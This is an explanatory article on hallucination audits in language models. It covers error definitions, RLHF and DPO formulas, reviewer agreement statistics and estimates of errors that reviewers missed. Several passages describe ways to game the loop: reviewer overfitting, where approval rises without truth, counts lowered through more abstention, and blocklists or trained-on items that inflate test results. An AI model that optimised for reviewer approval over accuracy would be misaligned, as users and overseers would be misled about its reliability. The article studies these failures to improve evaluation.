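# Human feedback from hallucination audits: RLHF, prompt revision, blocklists and overfitting to reviewers

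## Hallucinations, audits and the feedback loop

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source in its prompt. (A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, starting from a text called the prompt.) A hallucination audit is an organised review in which people check a set of a model's answers and record the hallucinations. These reviewers may be paid annotators, experts in a field or ordinary users who report a mistake. A flagged case is a prompt and answer in which a reviewer has marked an error. Developers use flagged cases to retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, block known errors or test the next version, and then they audit again.

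An audit can cover a very large number of items when each one is simple to check, as with whether a scientific reference exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references across 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Most claims are harder to check, and the audit's results then depend a good deal on what the reviewer compares them with.

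### What counts as a hallucination

A reviewer can check a statement against the world or against a document that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) has an example of each. If a supplied article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying that the regulator rejected it contradicts the document. The claim that "the Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885" is false regardless of any supplied document, because no such animal existed.

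Researchers use different names for this division. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the prompt supplied. Other researchers distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which go beyond it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an intrinsic hallucination. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Augenstein and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use, and to treat factuality separately because judging it requires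 an outside authority.

This disagreement affects how reviewers label summaries. A summary might repeat a mistake from its source article or add a correct fact that the article doesn't contain. Two careful reviewers could label these sentences differently and both be right, if one checks them against the article and the other uses a search engine. An audit that doesn't specify beforehand what to check against will therefore pass contradictory labels to the next step.

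Answers can also fail by omission, which means leaving out something the reader needed. For example, a summary of a drug trial that gives the benefit but not the side effects may contain no false sentence. An abstention is an answer in which the model says that it does not know. Neither is a hallucination, but both can make an answer less useful, and a developer can lower the hallucination count by increasing either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. That is correct, but a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would also have no hallucinations.

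### Why models guess

Part of the cause lies in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which developers fit a model to a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this produces errors even when the text contains none. Their argument turns the model into a classifier: count every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability as valid, and every other statement as an error. Then test that classifier on a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors. The result is a lower bound:

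rate of generated errors ≳ 2 × rate of misclassification

The full theorem subtracts two terms. The first is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and the second is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, as pretraining tends to ensure. Spelling follows patterns, so the classifier rarely misjudges it and the model rarely misspells. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays occur once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

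Legal and scientific citations fit this account badly, as Kalai and colleagues concede. Publications are mentioned in many places, so the theorem would allow a low error rate, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucination. They suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. Missing knowledge is also not always the cause. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which was meant. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.23% in the version that depended most on recall. Many errors occurred even when the model had correctly answered the relevant factual questions separately. A reviewer can therefore mark an answer wrong without knowing why the model got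 it wrong, and supplying the right fact may do little for a model that already had it.

Later training could in principle remove the guesses, but Kalai and colleagues stress that the way models are scored is an obstacle. Most benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher plain accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answered over three quarters of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, made far fewer errors.

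The same researchers tested a simple remedy in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, as calculated from their scores. Correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. It would compare more favorably under reward rules that give abstention some credit.

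### From judgements to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's recorded judgements to train a model to produce answers they prefer. Kalai and colleagues list it among the methods that have reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

1. Developers collect prompts and sample two or more answers to each from the starting model.
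2. Reviewers record which answer they judge better.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They adjust it until the gap between two scores predicts how often reviewers prefer one answer to the other. In the usual formula the probability of preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), so a gap of 2 points corresponds to a preference about 88% of the time.
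4. Developers train the policy, which is the model that will answer users. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) towards answers with higher scores.

The last step maximises this quantity:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is an answer to it. The policy in training is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The reward model's score is r(x, y), and E denotes the average over prompts and over the answers that π gives. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence, so the smaller β is, the further the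 policy will move from π₀ for a small gain in reward. Developers want a penalty of this kind because the reward model has learned from answers typical of π₀, and its scores for very different answers are unreliable.

The score r forecasts reviewers' approval, and no symbol in the expression stands for truth. If reviewers accepted a false statement as correct, the forecast includes that mistake.

### One flagged case and its four routes

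In the best-known case of legal hallucination, Mata v. Avianca, lawyers suing an airline in a New York federal court in 2023 filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's running database of court decisions about such material, records that when the lawyers were challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

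In a similar, hypothetical example, a lawyer asks an AI legal assistant for an appeals court decision excusing a passenger's late claim where the airline had lost the baggage records. The assistant cites Dellarosa v. Northline Air, with a court, year, volume and page. A reviewer searches the court's records, finds no such decision and flags the answer. A developer can then use the flagged answer in any or all of four ways.

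| Route | What it changes | How soon it acts | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | The model's weights | After the next training run, often weeks or months away | Reviewers' time, computing, retesting of unrelated abilities |
| New line in the prompt | The instructions that accompany each request | Within minutes of the edit | Extra text to process every time, needless abstentions |
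| Blocklist entry | The output, after the model has written it | Almost at once | Upkeep, good answers blocked by accident |
| Item in the regression set | Measurement only | At the next test | One more answer to run and grade for every version |

The Dellarosa answer has to be compared with another answer to serve as a training example. Suppose the reviewer compares it with "I found no decision on this point", and the reward model, after many such comparisons, scores the abstention 2 points higher. The exact solution of the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). If the starting model produced the fake citation four times as often as the abstention, then at β = 1 the odds drop from 4 to 1 to about 0.54 to 1. At β = 0.5 they are about 0.07 to 1, and at β = 2 the fake citation is still the likelier of the two. No positive β reduces the fake citation's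 probability to zero. Real training only approximates this solution, and one comparison would hardly change the reward model. The pattern that training extracts from a few hundred such comparisons matters more. It might be that invented cases are bad, or only that answers with volume and page numbers are.

Adding an instruction to the prompt has a broader immediate effect. The developer might write, "Cite only decisions that the search tool has returned, and say so if there are none." If the model follows it, this instruction prevents citations of Dellarosa and every other fabricated case. The model's weights don't change, so another product built on the same model without that instruction will still have the fault.

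The blocklist is the narrowest and most predictable of these tools. A program compares each finished answer with a list of known errors and withholds any that match. If "Dellarosa v. Northline Air" is on the list, the program will always block it, but it will miss "Dellarosa v. Northline Airways" unless someone has written a looser rule. It also can't catch new fabrications that aren't on the list yet.

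The regression set is the stored collection of flagged cases on which developers test each new version. Adding the case to it shows whether the old failure has come back, but doesn't directly protect users. The other routes can also distort the test result. If the blocklist is running during the test, Dellarosa will never appear, whatever the weights would have produced. If developers trained on the same case, a pass may mean only that the model has learned that one item. To find out whether fabricated citations in general have become rarer, developers need newly drawn answers that played no part in training, prompt revision or the choice between versions.

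### Truer answers, or errors somewhere else

Claim precision, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, is one measure of whether the feedback loop makes answers truer. Reviewers' approval can rise without a matching rise in truth, a failure called reviewer overfitting.

The other question is whether the loop only displaces errors, so that a fall in one kind comes with a rise in another kind or in some other problem, such as abstention. The courts offer a suggestive example. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief containing 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, observed that the problem used to be fake cases, which are easier to spot, but now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. A tool that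 checked only whether each cited case exists would have found little wrong with that brief. In the Dellarosa example, displacement would mean that the model stops inventing decisions but starts misquoting real ones.

Elrod also wrote that the problem was getting worse, but counts since then suggest the opposite. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database, logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. He may well be right, but the database mostly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. That number falls when models err less, when lawyers check more, or when the remaining errors are harder for a judge to notice. Separating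 these explanations would require counting each kind of error, along with omissions and abstentions, on fresh samples.

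## How auditors label errors, and how many they miss

People flag a case only when they notice something wrong, and what they notice depends on which answers they read, what evidence they have and how finely they divide each answer.

### Choosing the answers

An auditor can sample real traffic at random, collect answers that users complained about, or write adversarial prompts, which are designed to make the model fail. Only random sampling can show how often the model errs in ordinary use, but adversarial prompts reveal more errors per hour of reviewing.

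Auditors who sample real traffic still have to choose which conversations to include. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built the AuthenHallu dataset from a public log of one million chats recorded in 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, then removed unsafe ones and those with very short or long questions, which left about 48,000. They grouped the questions by topic, discarded groups full of stories and computer code because such answers are hard to judge objectively, and drew 400 conversations from the remaining groups in proportion to their size. Reviewers found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%), and in 60% of the answers about maths and numbers. The 31.4% is not quite the error rate of the whole log, because the researchers took the conversations closest to the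 centre of each group. Unusual requests therefore had little chance of selection, and models may well do worse on those.

HalluScore is at the other extreme. It is one of two Arabic datasets used in a 2026 competition that Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) describe in *Halluscoring 2026*. It contains 827 questions, kept because models consistently hallucinated on them, and answers from 17 models. Such a dataset provides many flagged cases, but its error rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter hallucinations.

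### Labelling one answer

Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH*, set out an unusually detailed procedure. The reviewer receives a question, a reference document and an answer divided into sentences, and takes each sentence in turn:

1. Decide whether the sentence contains any factual claim. If it doesn't, mark it "No Fact" and move on.
2. Copy out the reference fragment, meaning the passage of the document that bears on the claim.
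3. Choose the error type. The sentence has no hallucination if the document supports it, a contradictory one if the document conflicts with it, and an unverifiable one if the document has no evidence either way.
4. For either type of hallucination, write a correction, which may be a replacement or a deletion.

One example is an answer about the mathematical work of Omar Khayyam. The first sentence, which calls him a mathematician and poet known for algebra and geometry, passes. The second credits him with a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The reference document instead lists a work on dividing a quadrant of a circle, so the sentence is labeled "contradictory" and the correction replaces the title with the one in the document. The third sentence mentions contributions to the decimal system, for which the document has no evidence, and the correction deletes them. The last sentence,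 which expresses hope that the reply is helpful, is labeled "No Fact".

After correction, the second sentence still calls the book a major work of geometry, which the copied fragment doesn't support. A sentence can contain several claims, and a reviewer who has found one fault may stop looking for others. Splitting answers into single claims reduces this risk but gives the reviewer more judgements to make.

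The count also depends on the unit. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of chat tools answering questions about a set of documents, a faulty answer contained 1.5 errors on average for ChatGPT, 3 for NotebookLM and 4 for Gemini. Counting faulty answers would hide that difference. Ji and colleagues also found that errors cluster. An English sentence was hallucinated 58.51% of the time if an earlier sentence in the answer had been, and 14.61% of the time otherwise. They conclude that errors build on one another, which may be true, but some of the gap must come from pooling two very different kinds of answer. GPT-3.5 wrote one kind with the document, and about 9% of its English sentences were hallucinated. An early version of InternLM wrote the other kind without the document, and 57% were. A sentence that follows an error is therefore more likely to come from an InternLM answer, where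 hallucinations are more common anyway.

The ANAH labels give an error's type but not its severity. The reviewers in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* labeled both, and rated half of the hallucinations as moderate. But they put almost every error under the type "miscellaneous", which gives a developer little idea of what to fix.

Ji and colleagues estimate that a reviewer needs about 20 minutes to label each answer, so one person would need nearly 1,500 hours for their 4,398 answers. To save labour, they had GPT-4 draft the labels. Reviewers corrected the drafts, more experienced reviewers checked the corrections, and experts in language processing accepted or returned the result. GPT-4's error types matched the final human ones 87% of the time, which probably overstates its accuracy because the reviewers started from its drafts. The match was only 76% for unverifiable sentences, which are harder to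 judge because the reviewer has to be satisfied that nothing in the document supports them.

### How far reviewers agree

When two people label the same answers, the obvious measure is the share on which they agree. But some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two reviewers, removes it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they usually do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

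As models improve and errors get rarer, kappa can fall even though reviewers agree on as many answers as before. Suppose two reviewers read 100 answers, each flags 50, and 45 of their flags coincide. They agree on 90 answers, the 45 that both flagged and the 45 that both passed. Chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If each instead flags only 10 answers and 5 of the flags coincide, they still agree on 90 answers, but two people flagging a tenth of answers at random would agree on 82%, so kappa drops to 0.44.

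Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers. Observed agreement is the share of reviewer pairs that agree, averaged over the answers, and chance agreement comes from all reviewers' pooled labels. With three reviewers, a unanimous verdict counts as 1 and a two-to-one split as a third, because only one of the three pairs agrees. Ren and colleagues report a kappa of 0.591 for the first half of AuthenHallu. If their reviewers flagged about 31.4% of answers, the rate in the finished dataset, they split on roughly a quarter of the answers.

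Other audits report much higher figures. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues had two people label 300 short answers to quiz-style questions. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), reviewers compared an original text with a copy that the researchers had altered. The Arabic competition's second dataset, HalluTruthQA, has answers that experts verified in advance.

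| Audit | What reviewers worked from | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| AuthenHallu (Ren and colleagues) | Real chats, which come with no answer key | 0.59 (Fleiss) |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Short reference answers, with web search allowed | 0.81 (Cohen) |
| *Halluverse-M^3* | An original text beside its edited copy | 0.83 on average (Cohen) |
| HalluTruthQA (Alansari and colleagues) | Answers verified by experts | 0.92 for hallucinated or not; 0.86 for broad and 0.80 for narrow error types (Cohen) |
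| HalluScore (Alansari and colleagues) | Verified answers and supporting evidence | 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model (Cohen) |

Much of the difference probably comes from whether reviewers are given the verified answer and its evidence. Those who are only need to compare two texts, while those reviewing a real chat have to work out what is true. In HalluTruthQA, agreement also fell as the labels got finer.

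The error count also depends on what counts as an error. A third of the hallucinations in AuthenHallu are "input-conflicting", meaning the answer doesn't fit the request. In one example, a user asks how to make amphetamines and the model describes what amphetamines are. A reviewer looking for false statements could easily pass that answer. Valjakka and colleagues gave their reviewers a tighter rule. Reviewers first compared each answer with the reference and used outside sources only if the reference wasn't enough to decide. They accepted true details missing from the reference, but a single false detail made the whole answer a hallucination. If the reference answer is "Paris", then "Paris, founded in 1887" counts as a hallucination, but "I am not sure" does not.

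Their two reviewers agreed least (kappa 0.69) on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The questions may be harder to judge, but a length limit had also cut off nearly two thirds of the answers mid-text.

Audits also settle disagreements between reviewers in different ways. In AuthenHallu, a lead reviewer decided, and only one person then labelled the second half of the data. HalluTruthQA sent disputes back to a subject expert, while the *Halluverse-M^3* reviewers talked until they agreed. Valjakka and colleagues kept the first reviewer's labels and used the second reviewer's only to measure reliability.

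None of these figures measures how many errors the reviewers missed. Two reviewers can agree perfectly because they overlooked the same false statement. This is more likely when they use an answer key that is wrong about the statement or doesn't cover it.

### When a language model points to the error

A developer can look for missed errors by having a language model suggest candidates, which people then check. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) applied this method to an existing set of human labels, and the number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. If the additions are correct, the original labelers had missed at least about 24% of the errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, also found that individual reviewers missed factual errors that an adjudicator, a person who rules on disputed labels, later confirmed.

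Adjudicators may be finding real mistakes, but a confident explanation may also sway them. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) provide data on this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*. They took two datasets of news summaries that people had already labelled and asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find any content that the article didn't support. Each model gave a reason and quoted the offending words. When the two models and the original label did not all agree, two adjudicators decided, and they could see the original label and the models' reasons and quotations. They ruled on 141 cases.

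The adjudicators often overturned the human label. When both models' labels differed from the human label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one dataset and 55 of 63 in the other. Across both datasets, they agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models flagged an error in a summary that people had passed, but in only 27 of the 40 cases where both models passed a summary that people had flagged.

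The explanation may be innocent. An original reviewer reading the whole summary could have overlooked a phrase that is easy to check against an article of about 360 words once it is quoted. The adjudicators also didn't simply defer to any model. When GPT-5 Mini disagreed with both Gemini and the human label, they agreed with it in only 4 of 22 cases.

Yet the same pattern would appear if people anchor on the claimed error and look for grounds to uphold it. In most of those 22 cases, GPT-5 Mini was the model that had rated the summary as fine. Two of the study's authors served as adjudicators and applied their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided, and each model had a vote. Atasoy and colleagues themselves suggest that seeing the reasons can influence decisions.

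A comparison group would help separate the two effects. Some adjudicators would see only the article and the summary, and others would also see reasons for believing in errors that the researchers had made up. If people accepted many of the made-up errors, anchoring would be a serious problem. Without such a test, it seems fair to conclude that the original labels missed real errors, but not to trust the size of the correction. The adjudicators also didn't look at summaries on which both models and the original label agreed, so any error that all three missed is still unlabeled.

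### Standards that change during the audit

Reviewers' standards can change even when nobody tries to influence them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine programmers grade a language model's outputs using a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. The model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. The programmers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to start grading to discover what those criteria were. The researchers call the resulting changes criteria drift.

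Some of the drift came from participants wanting to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen. Other participants reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink a rule about hashtags when some outputs contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike". One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

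The study is small and isn't about hallucination. Reviewers can judge factual claims more consistently than formatting, since a court either issued a decision or didn't. But hallucination reviewers also make many judgement calls, such as whether "about 500" fairly represents 460, or whether to flag a harmless detail missing from the source. The troubling case for an audit is the proper-noun one, where participants loosened their standard because the model kept failing it. A reviewer who did the same would record fewer errors in the second half of a batch even though the model hadn't changed.

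Shankar and colleagues doubt that more practice would settle reviewers' criteria, because their participants adapted the criteria to whatever outputs they were seeing. A new model or prompt produces new outputs, which could make the criteria shift again. Reviewers can at least check how far their criteria have shifted by regrading some early answers at the end, without seeing their first grades.

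### Estimating what both reviewers missed

If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many errors neither found. Suppose A finds 40 errors in a batch, B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B caught 20 of A's 40, which suggests that B catches about half of all errors. If so, B's 30 are about half of the total, which is then about 60. Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so there are about 10 that neither found.

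Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces this argument for proofreaders to the mathematician George Pólya. Let e be the unknown number of errors, and let p and q be the two readers' chances of catching any one of them. The first reader then finds about a = pe errors and the second about b = qe. If they work independently, both find about c = pqe. Multiplying a by b and dividing by c cancels p and q:

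ab/c = (pe × qe)/(pqe) = e

With the numbers above, the formula gives 40 × 30/20 = 60. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) dates it to work on migrating fish in 1896. Software engineers later applied it to the faults that inspectors find in programs, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

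The formula fails at the extremes. If all of B's errors were also on A's list, it would imply that nobody had missed anything, and if the lists had nothing in common, it would give an infinite total. A common adjustment, Chapman's estimate, is (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1, which stays finite and gives 59.5 here. Its standard error is about 5, so even if chance is the only source of error, the true total could easily be anywhere between 50 and 70. Klazar proved that the simple formula is usually close when independent readers face a great many errors, but his bound gives no guarantee for 60 errors at these detection rates.

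Chance is the smaller worry. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists the conditions for the method, which include independent detection and an equal chance of catching every item. Hallucinations don't meet the second condition. A wrong capital city is easy to spot, and a subtly altered quotation is not. Suppose that the batch really contains 40 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones. A catches 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, B catches 60% and 7.5%, and within each kind they work independently. On average they would find:

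| Kind of error | True number | A finds | B finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 32 | 24 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Subtle | 80 | 8 | 6 | 0.6 | 66.6 |
| Total | 120 | 40 | 30 | 19.8 | 69.8 |

After rounding, the auditor sees the same 40, 30 and 20 as before and again estimates 60 errors with 10 missed. There are actually 120, and the reviewers missed 70. Both lists consist mostly of obvious errors, so they overlap a lot, which makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) notes that unequal chances of detection can make two lists dependent even when the people compiling them work independently. This kind of dependence makes the estimate too low. The lists become more dependent if reviewers share a search engine or see the same model's suggestions.

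Mistakes in the lists raise the estimate instead. If 5 of the errors that only B found are false alarms, B's true count is 25 and the estimate should have been 50. If A marks a date and B marks the whole sentence around it, a program may fail to match them, and losing 4 such matches would raise the estimate from 60 to 75. An auditor therefore has to remove false alarms and match the remaining errors by hand before calculating the estimate. The remaining bias comes mostly from hard errors, so the result is best read as a minimum.

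### What user reports leave out

User reports cost little to collect and come from real use, but very few users send any. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) describes a tool that answers questions about scientific papers. In nine weeks, the tool received 30,200 questions and 2,433 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, about one for every twelve questions. Of those ratings, 85% were positive. Among the written comments that weren't positive, the most common was a request for more detail, ahead of complaints about wrong or missing references. This doesn't show that the tool's references were nearly always right, because users may not have checked them. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), an interview study, people who were short of time or had little at stake passed on a chatbot's output after minimal checking, so they had no corrections to send.

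Users can only report errors they recognise. In a survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had met hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. Of those who had, more than half said they recognised the hallucinations by their poor content quality. A well-written falsehood lacks that clue, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

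The number of reports about a kind of error depends on how often it occurs, how often users notice it and how often they report it. Suppose a model makes 1,000 arithmetic mistakes and invents 1,000 court decisions. Users notice half of the arithmetic mistakes and 2% of the invented decisions, and report 5% of what they notice. The developer receives 25 reports about arithmetic and one about invented decisions. If the developer then fixes all the arithmetic mistakes, reports fall by 96%, but half of the errors remain.

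Whether users catch an error also depends on what they know. A lawyer would know how to check the invented Dellarosa decision, but a passenger with a lost suitcase probably wouldn't, and might thank the assistant for its help. Users also flag true answers they dislike and approve false ones that sound confident or agree with them.

User reports can reveal rare failures that a random sample of a few hundred answers would probably miss. But a test set drawn from them, such as the user-flagged conversations OpenAI uses to test its models, leaves out any type of error that users never recognise. To find these errors, an auditor has to give randomly chosen answers to reviewers who know the subject and have time to check the sources.

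## Training a model on reviewers' labels and corrections

A reviewer who finds a false claim can simply label another answer as better, or give more detail by marking the wrong words or correcting them. Training on the more detailed labels tends to work better, but training on a true correction can still make the model less accurate.

### Comparing whole answers

The formula that turns the gap between two reward scores into a probability of preference is called the Bradley–Terry model and dates from 1952. Call the answer that the reviewer preferred y_w and the other one y_l. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the average over all comparisons of

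−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training changes the scores much more.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

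r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a scaling term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β · m), where m = log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − log(π₀(y_w|x)/π₀(y_l|x))

The margin m measures how far the odds between the two answers have moved since training began. In the Dellarosa example, the starting model favoured the invented decision over the abstention by 4 to 1. At that point m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. When the two answers become equally likely, m is log 4 and, at β = 1, the loss is 0.22. But the loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it falls just as much if both answers become less likely and the invented decision's probability drops faster. Some of the lost probability may then go to a different invented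 decision.

DPO can also penalize true claims in long answers. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model writes one at a time, and DPO gives every token the same weight. If a rejected answer contains nine true claims and one false one, training penalizes all ten. With a large number of comparisons, the true claims should also appear in preferred answers, and the unfair penalties should roughly cancel. The penalties won't cancel if the false claims come with something that reviewers like, such as detail.

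Reviewers also find it hard to give one verdict on an answer with several faults. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on overall preferences, and it picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model trained only to predict which answer left out less information was right 70.9% of the time.

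### Two early uses at OpenAI

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on comparisons of whole answers. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This difference can't be attributed to the comparisons alone, because OpenAI had first trained the model on answers the contractors wrote.

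The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, although the larger ones did better. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest model offered several theories and attributed one to "some experts". When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspect that some of this hedging arose because they told the contractors to reward epistemic humility (openness about what one doesn't know). The contractors may have favoured answers that merely sounded humble, and the reward model would have learned that preference.

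The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes a process closer to a full audit loop. OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual and used them to gather more comparisons for its reward models. It also reviewed flagged data and, where it could, built a "factual" set for judging new answers. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding statements that the supplied text didn't support.

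GPT-4 also had a different pretrained model, so these gains don't isolate the effect of feedback. The TruthfulQA results are more informative. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on that test before RLHF and much better afterwards, though OpenAI hadn't checked whether the RLHF data contained the test's questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, meaning the probability it gave an answer usually matched how often such answers were right. Calibration was significantly worse after the later stages of training, so the probabilities would have been less useful to a developer who wanted the model to abstain when it was unsure.

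### Marking the words that are wrong

Wu and colleagues had a version of Google's T5 use supplied passages to answer ambiguous questions, then asked reviewers to mark each error in its long answers and give the error's type. Reviewers looked for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, claims that were wrong or that the passages didn't support, and missing information. They often disagreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore trained a factuality reward model that gives each sentence +1 or −1. A relevance model does the same for each part of a sentence, and a completeness model scores the whole answer.

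During training, each reward arrives at the last token of the text that it judges:

reward at token t = Σ wₖ · Rₖ(segment ending at t) − β log(π(token t)/π₀(token t))

Rₖ is the score from reward model k, and wₖ is its weight, which was 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for each of the others. The sum includes only segments that end at that token. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

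In the researchers' illustration, a user asks whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. The model's first sentence says that it takes longer, and its second gives the reason that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence receives +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The second is true and receives +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality, and the full answer receives +0.3 for completeness at the end. A whole-answer reward model would give a single score, −0.35 here, without locating the error. The sentence-level rewards don't fully isolate the error either, since the algorithm also credits earlier tokens with part of the reward that comes later. The rewards for this answer add up to +0.9 even though its first sentence is false.

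Before reinforcement learning, the factuality reward model classified 74.9% of the sentences in the model's test answers as correct. This rose to 78.1% after training on overall preferences and 81.6% after training on span labels. The reward model is a poor measure of the span-trained model's improvement because it also supplied the reward during that training, but human reviewers who marked errors in 200 test answers ranked the methods in the same order. On overall quality, the span-trained model won 30.5% of comparisons, lost 24.5% and tied the rest. Both kinds of feedback took reviewers about six minutes per question.

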